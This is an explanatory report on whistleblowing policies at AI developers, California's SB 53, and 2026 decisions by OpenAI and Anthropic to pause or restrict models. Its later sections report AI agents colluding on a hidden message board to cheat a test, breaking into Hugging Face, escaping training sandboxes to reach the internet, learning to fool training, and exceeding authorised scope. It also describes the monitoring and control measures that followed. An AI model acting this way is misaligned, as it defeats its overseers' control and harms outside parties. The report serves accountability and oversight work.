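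Whether a case goes to a safety review or a misconduct investigation could decide its outcome. If senior executives knowingly released a model before a required test had finished, the safety review could end with the finding that the right people had made an informed decision. A misconduct investigator would have to ask whether the executives had broken the rules.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies, had evaluated OpenAI's 2024 policy and sent the company its criticisms. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the revised policy at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. It still found no right of appeal and no sign that OpenAI measures how well the system works.

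### Which developers publish their policies

In July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign urging AI developers to publish their policies. At the time, according to AIWI (2025), OpenAI was the only frontier developer that had done so. Anthropic published its policy that December. The table shows what each developer had made public as of the latest available evidence.

| Developer | Whistleblowing policy | Evidence from |
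|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published October 2024, revised January 2026 | January 2026 |
| Anthropic | Published December 2025, but only for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | March 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct is public, but its internal policies are not | January 2026 |
| xAI | Has a policy but keeps it private | January 2026 |
| Meta | Not published | January 2026 |
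| Mistral | Not published, or only in fragments | December 2025 |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | No clear whistleblowing channel | June 2026 |

Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it did have a public policy, and pointed to Google's code of conduct. AIWI does not count the code as one because it does not set out the internal procedures an employee would have to rely on.

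Under Anthropic's whistleblowing policy, staff can report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if the report is about the officer. In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), AIWI noted that separate, unpublished policies covered other violations. Anthropic posted an updated version of the whistleblowing policy in March 2026.

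This leaves a gap, because Anthropic wrote a different document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet SB 53. An employee could look up how to report a breach of the voluntary policy. But if she saw a breach of the compliance framework alone, the version published in December 2025 would have referred her to a policy that was not public.

xAI's answers to the 2025 survey show what a private policy can leave out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said that their policies covered breaches of the company's safety framework, and credible safety concerns that broke no rule. xAI said that its policy covered only violations of the law. SB 53 has probably widened that policy without xAI changing a word, since a large developer that breaks its framework now breaks the law.

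A good policy also does little for staff if the company punishes people who speak out. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) called Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable in quality, but said that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Transformer reports that Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, from promoting her book criticising the company. The book was not about AI safety, but an AI researcher at Meta who spoke out could reasonably expect similar treatment.

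### Reasons to publish and to withhold

The campaign's best argument is that outsiders can find faults in a policy before an employee has to depend on it. For example, AIWI noticed that OpenAI's 2024 policy relied heavily on the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, not the person reporting. OpenAI later gave its compliance team the central role. This is only weak evidence that publication improved the policy, because OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before it received the criticisms.

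Publication also lets people check how a company treats complaints before they take a job there. Employees may need this information badly. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, showing that 75% of people in successful cases in 2021 had first reported the problem inside their company, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. The two figures probably describe different groups, but if they described the same one, people who reported internally first would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as the others. An employer can also hardly retaliate against someone whose report it never hears about. Still, an employee has good reason to find out how a channel works before using it.

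Companies have given few reasons for keeping their policies private. In the 2025 survey, xAI left the explanation blank, and Anthropic said it expected to share more soon. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about publishing. One AI company, which AIWI has not named, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. This is a serious concern about what employees may disclose, since an engineer who sent a journalist the design of an unreleased model could do real damage, whatever her motives. But it is a poor argument for hiding a company's whistleblowing policy, which need only explain whom to contact and what happens next. AIWI says that such policies contain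 no trade secrets, and OpenAI has published its own while forbidding staff to reveal confidential technology.

A better objection is that publishing a policy proves little about how a company treats the reports it receives. AIWI accepts this and also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many people report anonymously and how often retaliation follows.

### What SB 53 gives employees

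SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", whom the California Legislature defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear how many people this includes, and a court may have to decide. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, the whistleblower part of the Act counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident if it causes a loss of property. A broad reading would therefore cover everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks.

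A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's rules for developers, which include the duty to comply with the framework. She can also report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. She needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but does not have to be right.

The Act protects her if she tells the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not mention journalists or the public. A frontier developer may not retaliate against her for such a report or have a contract that prevents it, so exit terms like OpenAI's could not lawfully stop her from going to the Attorney General.

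If a company dismisses an employee who made a report, she must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues.

#### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must provide a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The developer must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

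The channel accepts reports made in good faith, but the Act protects employees against retaliation only if they had "reasonable cause", a higher standard. LawAI warns that an employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel correctly and still have no claim under the Act if the company identified and punished her.

AIWI found that OpenAI's 2026 policy did not commit the company to monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may provide both anyway, and the Act does not explicitly require the policy to mention them. But an employee who read only the policy would not know to expect them.

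#### Notice of rights

Frontier developers must also give covered employees a clear notice of their rights and responsibilities under these rules. Published summaries differ on how they must do this. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says that employers must both post notices at work and send a written notice every year, which employees must acknowledge. It adds that employers must give this notice to all employees.

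The statute says otherwise on both points. It tells developers to give notice "by doing either of the following", so the two methods are alternatives:

- The developer keeps a notice on display in every workplace, gives new covered employees an equivalent notice, and periodically sends one to those who work remotely.
- The developer sends each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and ensures that they all receive and acknowledge it.

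The duty extends only to covered employees. The Labor Code wording reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) matches the wording of the Act that the Governor signed.

A developer can comply with the first method by putting up a poster, without checking that anyone has read it. The second method gives better evidence that staff received the notice, though an engineer can acknowledge an email without reading it.

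Both notices concern the right to report. SB 53 does not require developers to train staff in the framework, or even to tell them it exists. The closest requirement is that the framework describe the internal governance practices that will ensure its implementation. A company might include training among these practices, and would then have to provide it, but it could choose others instead. California's ordinary workplace rule is stricter, since it requires every employer to train staff in the hazards of their jobs.

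Any employee can read the published framework, but an engineer who does not know it applies to her work has no reason to look it up.

### How much do staff know?

There is very little direct evidence about how well staff at AI developers know their company's safety framework. AIWI says that many employees do not know their company's reporting system exists until it is too late, but it gives no figure, and the claim concerns the reporting system rather than the safety rules.

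The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of companies included 16 questions about whistleblowing, such as who oversees the process and how quickly reports get a response. None covered whether staff had received training or could find the policy. Companies answered for themselves, so a company could score well even if its engineers had never heard of the reporting channel.

The European Union's Code of Practice is more relevant to the question. It says that in a healthy risk culture, for example, companies tell workers about the whistleblower policy every year, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). This too concerns the right to report, and it doesn't show that companies actually tell their workers.

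Anthropic has promised to measure compliance with its reporting policy through monitoring and through internal and external reviews. AIWI says the company has informally shared some information about how staff use its reporting system. Figures on the number of reports would be useful but hard to interpret. If a company with 3,000 staff received no reports in a year, it might have followed its framework perfectly, or its staff might not know what the framework requires or might be afraid to report.

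The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gives an indirect reason for doubt. OpenAI conceded that its framework was ambiguous, so an engineer who had read all of it could not have been sure what the rule was unless somebody had told her how the company interpreted it.

Interviews like those Cal/OSHA expects its inspectors to conduct could measure staff knowledge fairly cheaply. An auditor could ask 50 engineers at an AI developer which tests a model must pass before release, and what they would do if it had not passed them. American employers must show that they communicated a rule before they can blame a worker for breaking it, but SB 53 does not require a developer to prove that its engineers knew the framework.

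### An engineer sees a skipped test

A hypothetical engineer at a large developer in California works on making models run faster. In its framework, the company says it will test before each release whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. While checking how the company's computers were used, she notices that the test never ran for a new model due for release in two days.

She may not realise that anything is wrong. SB 53 did not require the company to train her in the framework. Her work has nothing to do with critical safety incidents, so she is probably not a covered employee, and the company did not have to send her the annual notice. If it displayed a poster instead, she may have walked past it, but the poster describes the rights of covered employees.

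Even if she finds the framework on the company's website and reads the promise, she can't be certain that the company has broken it. Another team may have run the test on different computers, or the company may have changed the framework last week and not yet published the new version. If the release goes ahead, she could compare the model report with what she saw, but by then the model would be public.

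An employee in California who reports that her company skipped a promised test has legal protection. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees whom its own whistleblower protections don't cover. Skipping the test is itself a violation, so she can report it without showing that the model is dangerous.

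Her protection depends on whom she tells:

- If she tells her manager, the Attorney General or another government agency, section 1102.5 protects her.
- If she tells a friend on the safety team, it protects her only if the friend has the authority to investigate or correct the violation.
- If she posts about it online, neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 protects her.

Access to the anonymous channel is less certain. The Act guarantees it only to covered employees, although LawAI thinks all employees can most likely use it to report violations of the law. OpenAI opens its Integrity Line to everyone who works there, so employees who aren't covered can use it too.

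The wording of the framework matters even more. If the company had promised only that it "may test for biological risks where appropriate", skipping the test would probably not break the law. A covered employee would still be protected if she reported the model as a catastrophic danger and had reasonable cause to believe that it was one. The engineer would not be protected, because section 1102.5 covers only violations of the law. A vague framework therefore removes legal protection from most employees who might object.

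She would have less legal protection as a contractor. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and section 1102.5 covers only employees. LawAI notes that developers often use contractors for safety testing, so some of the people most likely to notice a skipped test have the least protection. OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against contractors, but AIWI warns that workers often cannot enforce a company's internal policy in court.

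If the company dismissed the engineer for reporting, she could sue, and according to LawAI, the company would face the same heavy burden of proof as in a covered employee's case. The state could also fine the company up to $10,000 for retaliating, but that is only 1% of the $1 million maximum fine for skipping the test, which the company might avoid by silencing her. Damages and bad publicity might deter it more than the retaliation fine.

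From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of whistleblower reports under SB 53. The Act requires this summary to include only reports from covered employees, so the engineer's report might not appear in it.

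## Decisions to pause or restrict AI models in 2026

Outsiders seldom learn when an AI developer skips a test, but they usually hear when one stops training or holds back a model. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped training or held back a model, at considerable cost. Anyone can compare these decisions with the rules the companies had already published. The evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, press reports and one narrow outside investigation, and it shows what they did more clearly than why.

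### OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company published this rule in April 2025, 16 months before it thought any of its models might qualify.

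The rule requires OpenAI to stop only until it has specified the standard, which it could do quickly. The framework separately requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is in development. OpenAI's executives decide whether the safeguards do so, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group and oversight from a board committee.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had Critical cyber capabilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls.

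On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model and judged its safeguards good enough for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). At first, only a small group of testers would be able to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

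It is hard to tell whether OpenAI obeyed the rule to halt. It never stopped all work on Astra. It could argue that it had specified the necessary controls by 7 August, since it paused the work that fell short of them, or that the duty to halt began only when it formally designated the model. But OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had spent the weeks since July defining stronger security requirements and starting to introduce them. It published its fullest account of the safeguards a Critical model needs on 1 September. If no adequate standard existed until then, OpenAI should have halted development in August, but it let some training continue.

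OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Astra reached that level while the 2025 version was still in force.

Still, the threshold had at least one effect that we can separate from that of the Hugging Face attack in July. After the attack, OpenAI began to require automated monitoring of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) and of evaluations. This applied whenever a model at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. Once OpenAI thought that Astra might be Critical, it extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. The attack cannot easily explain why OpenAI treated Astra more strictly than other capable models, particularly as Astra was not involved in it. The monitoring also took substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimated at roughly 20% of the amount used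 by the work being monitored.

The threshold's effect on Astra's release is less certain. The framework lists limiting access to trusted users as a safeguard, so the restrictions follow from it. But even without a policy, OpenAI would have had good reason to limit access to a model that could break into well-protected systems. In November, it also released another Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

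OpenAI's rule to halt development probably isn't legally binding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, describes its top level of cyber risk in almost the same words as the Critical threshold. It bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but does not require it to stop developing one.

### OpenAI pauses training twice

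OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, partly to find ways to cheat on a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let work resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

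The Preparedness Framework did not specifically require any of these pauses. Its rule on halting depends on what a model can do, and OpenAI had not rated the research model Critical. Under the framework, if safeguards seem to be failing, OpenAI is to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. If someone has broken the policy, OpenAI must take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". A two-week pause is consistent with both passages, but a much milder response would be too.

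#### Whether OpenAI had broken its framework

OpenAI's framework may have required better protection before the attack. It requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber ability. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and more than a thousand agents were running. But OpenAI had not applied its public products' safeguards or its monitoring of models' reasoning to these tests.

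OpenAI probably broke its framework if a large evaluation counts as internal deployment; otherwise, the framework had a serious gap. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model in ambiguous cases, so the company would have judged its own compliance. In its account of the incident, OpenAI describes the missing safeguards as a contributing factor but does not call them a breach.

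OpenAI also had an incident response plan, and said in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, that it would use the plan to assess, investigate and escalate possible safety incidents. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Their repairs happened to erase it, and the tests resumed. Within days, agents had rebuilt the board and were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several such warnings.

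This looks like a failure to implement the plan, though the plan itself may have been unclear. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. An engineer who did not know those things in May would have struggled to follow the plan.

#### The September pause

In August, OpenAI published a much more specific rule about when to stop. If its monitoring system issues a highest-priority alert, the response teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

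On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error, gained limited access to the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In July, security alerts did not lead OpenAI to the agents until 11 days after they regained internet access. The incidents were different, but the faster detection suggests that OpenAI had put its new monitoring rules into practice.

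OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Managers went well beyond the 30-minute rule, which covered only the activity that set off the alert. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI said in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published later that month, that it had used its strongest models to search for ways out of the new environment.

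Outside pressure may have contributed to both pauses. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack quiet. By September, OpenAI was under much closer scrutiny. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI later said it had paused at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

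#### What outside investigators examined

OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the July attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

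The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI had followed its policies. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explained that their agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its plans to fix the problems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI also asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period did not include the warnings in May. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI and did not see its report before publication.

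METR has since called for fuller investigations, which could take weeks or months. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they would establish which safeguards were active, trace the causes and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Investigators would still need to compare what staff did with what the framework and incident plan required, much as Pennsylvania's auditors checked whether safety committees had followed the rules.

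OpenAI reported that when it replayed the July attack with its expanded monitoring system, the system alerted the security team more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents had breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had tuned its monitors using what it learned from the attack, so they might do worse against an unfamiliar one.

### Anthropic halts tests and pauses some training

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside company testing the models' cyber abilities had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another incident from its own tests.

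Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, that it had paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, internal evaluations too. It had also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By the time of the announcement, both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed, but some environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better monitoring system.

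No published pledge to pause required this decision. Anthropic had dropped its main one in February, and even that might not have covered a tester's configuration error, because it concerned protections for more capable models. In its announcement, Anthropic describes pacing within a company as a series of decisions that put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, which leaves the choice to managers each time.

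The incidents prompted the pauses, and Anthropic found the incidents after another company's disclosure led it to check its own tests. It began to review its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. The earliest incident had happened in April, and Anthropic's written policies had not led it to check in the three months since. The office of US Representative Casar argued in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's replies suggested its own systems would ever have found that incident. Anthropic's response to news about a rival resembles Johnson's finding that OSHA's press releases improved safety at neighbouring firms.

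Anthropic then asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices. By default, testers should cut the test environment off from the internet, verify this before each evaluation, tell the model exactly what it may attack, and monitor it continuously. This is a rare public example of an AI developer giving safety rules directly to the people who have to follow them.

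#### Pauses before the incidents

Anthropic had stopped work earlier in the year, although there had been no public incident and no published policy required it to. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that the model was learning to fool the training process. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated those only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict criteria for when each team could return to its previous work.

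More recently, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. According to InfoCom, Anthropic told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

These decisions are evidence against the view that a company will stop only if it has promised to. But Anthropic described the spring pauses in an August announcement, when it was defending its record, and nobody outside the company has checked its account. Anthropic also admitted in the announcement that human reviewers sometimes dismissed the monitors' warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

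In August, Anthropic also argued publicly that it did not need to pause as OpenAI had, saying that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Given the dates, some of Anthropic's own training environments were probably on hold then. This is compatible with its argument, because Anthropic paused particular environments while OpenAI paused a whole type of training, but a reader of the August statements would not have known that Anthropic had paused anything. In September, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

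#### A required safeguard that was missing

The clearest evidence on compliance with a written policy comes from Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August. In May 2025 the company began releasing models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For the next 11 months the filters did not run on about 133 million conversations with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

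Anthropic's contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, so the risk may have been small. But the filters were among the company's main safeguards against this danger. The case shows that a developer can apply its policy to its best-known products and miss a large part of its other work, as OpenAI did with its internal tests. It also shows the value of regular risk reports, which Anthropic promised in the same revision that dropped its pledge to pause. The public learned about the gap from one of these reports.

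### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. For example, a model asked to fix one program might alter another without permission. OpenAI was still holding the model back in mid-November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*.

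The Preparedness Framework gave OpenAI grounds for this decision but did not require it. Under the framework, OpenAI must not release a High or Critical model unless its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A developer can show that a misaligned model is safe enough by arguing, for instance, that the model consistently follows instructions, or that people and other AI systems would catch it if it did not. But the framework sets no threshold for alignment, so a model that exceeded its authority in one task out of 1,000 might pass or fail, depending on the judgement of the Safety Advisory Group and the executives.

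Shortly beforehand, on 18 August, OpenAI had said that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. On 1 September it named staying within authorised scope as a particular focus of its work on the original Astra. The staff who tested GPT-6.1 Astra were therefore acting on a concern that OpenAI had already made public.

Of the four decisions, this is the best example of a company stopping before anyone was harmed. A test result prompted it, and releasing the model would have earned money. But the news came about a week after the September incident, when another escape by an OpenAI model would have been very damaging. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have shelved the same model in June.

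### How OpenAI changed its rules

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, saying it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current version. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the rewrite to the breach and Astra's cyber abilities. Axios reported that most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of its concerns were theoretical, although OpenAI had revised it substantially in April 2025.

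No replacement had been reported by early December 2026. OpenAI instead announced new rules in a series of posts. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. The company said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices. By November, according to The Insider, any research job in which a model acted as an agent needed an approved safety case.

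The table compares the 2025 framework with the rules OpenAI announced between August and November 2026.

| Question | Framework of April 2025 | Rules announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What calls for precautions? | Mainly what a model can do | What it can do, and how it behaves in training |
| When must work stop? | When a model is Critical, until OpenAI specifies a suitable standard | When staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false |
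| What does training require? | Security controls for High models, and further safeguards for Critical ones | Monitoring of all frontier reinforcement learning, and an approved safety case for agents |
| What protects internal tests? | Safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" of models with High cyber ability | Monitoring of all frontier evaluations, in environments without live internet access |
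| How does work stop? | No method given | A central system can stop a model within 35 seconds |

The new rules are much closer to daily work, because an engineer on call can follow a 30-minute limit without deciding whether a model presents "a qualitatively new threat". The rules also cover the gap that the July attack exposed.

But it is harder to hold a company to rules spread across several posts than to a single document with numbered versions and a list of changes. It is unclear whether OpenAI will keep the instruction to halt at the Critical level in the rewrite. It could reasonably replace the instruction with safety cases, which might be stricter in practice, since they apply before a model becomes Critical, or looser, if the company approves nearly all of them.

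OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds for AI developers. Under the proposal, which InfoCom reported on 1 December, companies would have to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to exceed a set level of ability. One measure of ability would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements in reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

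#### Outside assessors

OpenAI has since given outsiders more access. On 16 November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo will have six people there for four months to examine, among other things, whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would detect such attempts.

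In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the scheme fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised in September, which was to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction could matter most for questions about compliance, because an engineer may be the only source who can report that her team ignored a rule.

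Apollo's questions are mostly about how models behave. Its reports may reveal whether OpenAI's safeguards work without showing whether staff followed the Preparedness Framework.

### Did thresholds or incidents drive the decisions?

The Astra case offers some support for written thresholds. OpenAI had defined the danger long before it arose, so its managers did not have to first debate how much cyber ability was too much. They reached a conclusion one night and announced restrictions the next day. A manager who wants to delay a profitable model is in a stronger position if the company has already said publicly that such a model needs special treatment. OpenAI credits its framework with guiding it through this transition and an earlier one in biology.

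Sceptics can reply that the most disruptive decisions followed harm. OpenAI paused training after its agents attacked another company, and Anthropic halted its tests after its models entered real systems. OpenAI then announced that it would rewrite a framework that might otherwise have required it to stop all work on Astra.

The sceptics explain the pauses better, and the thresholds explain part of what happened to Astra. OpenAI's framework worked best for the danger it described most precisely, a model with exceptional cyber ability, and worked badly for one it barely covered, a less capable model escaping from a test. Changing the rules after an accident is not in itself a sign of bad faith, since a factory that learns of a new hazard should also revise its written programme. It would be more worrying if the revised framework dropped the instruction to halt without replacing it with something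 as demanding.

| Decision | Rule published beforehand | What the company did | Main prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra (August and September) | Halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI specifies a suitable standard | Paused some work, added safeguards and limited access to advanced cyber abilities | The threshold, with the July attack adding pressure |
| OpenAI pauses training (July to October) | July: review safeguards that seem to be failing. September: pause an activity if staff can't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes | Paused some training for two weeks, then training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days | Two incidents |
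| Anthropic halts external cyber tests and pauses higher-risk training (by August) | No specific duty to pause | Resumed the tests and most of the training after adding monitoring and new rules for testers | Its own incidents, which it found after OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Do not release a High or Critical model without sufficient safeguards, with no pass mark for alignment | Cancelled the October release and was still holding the model back in November | Internal tests, soon after the September incident |
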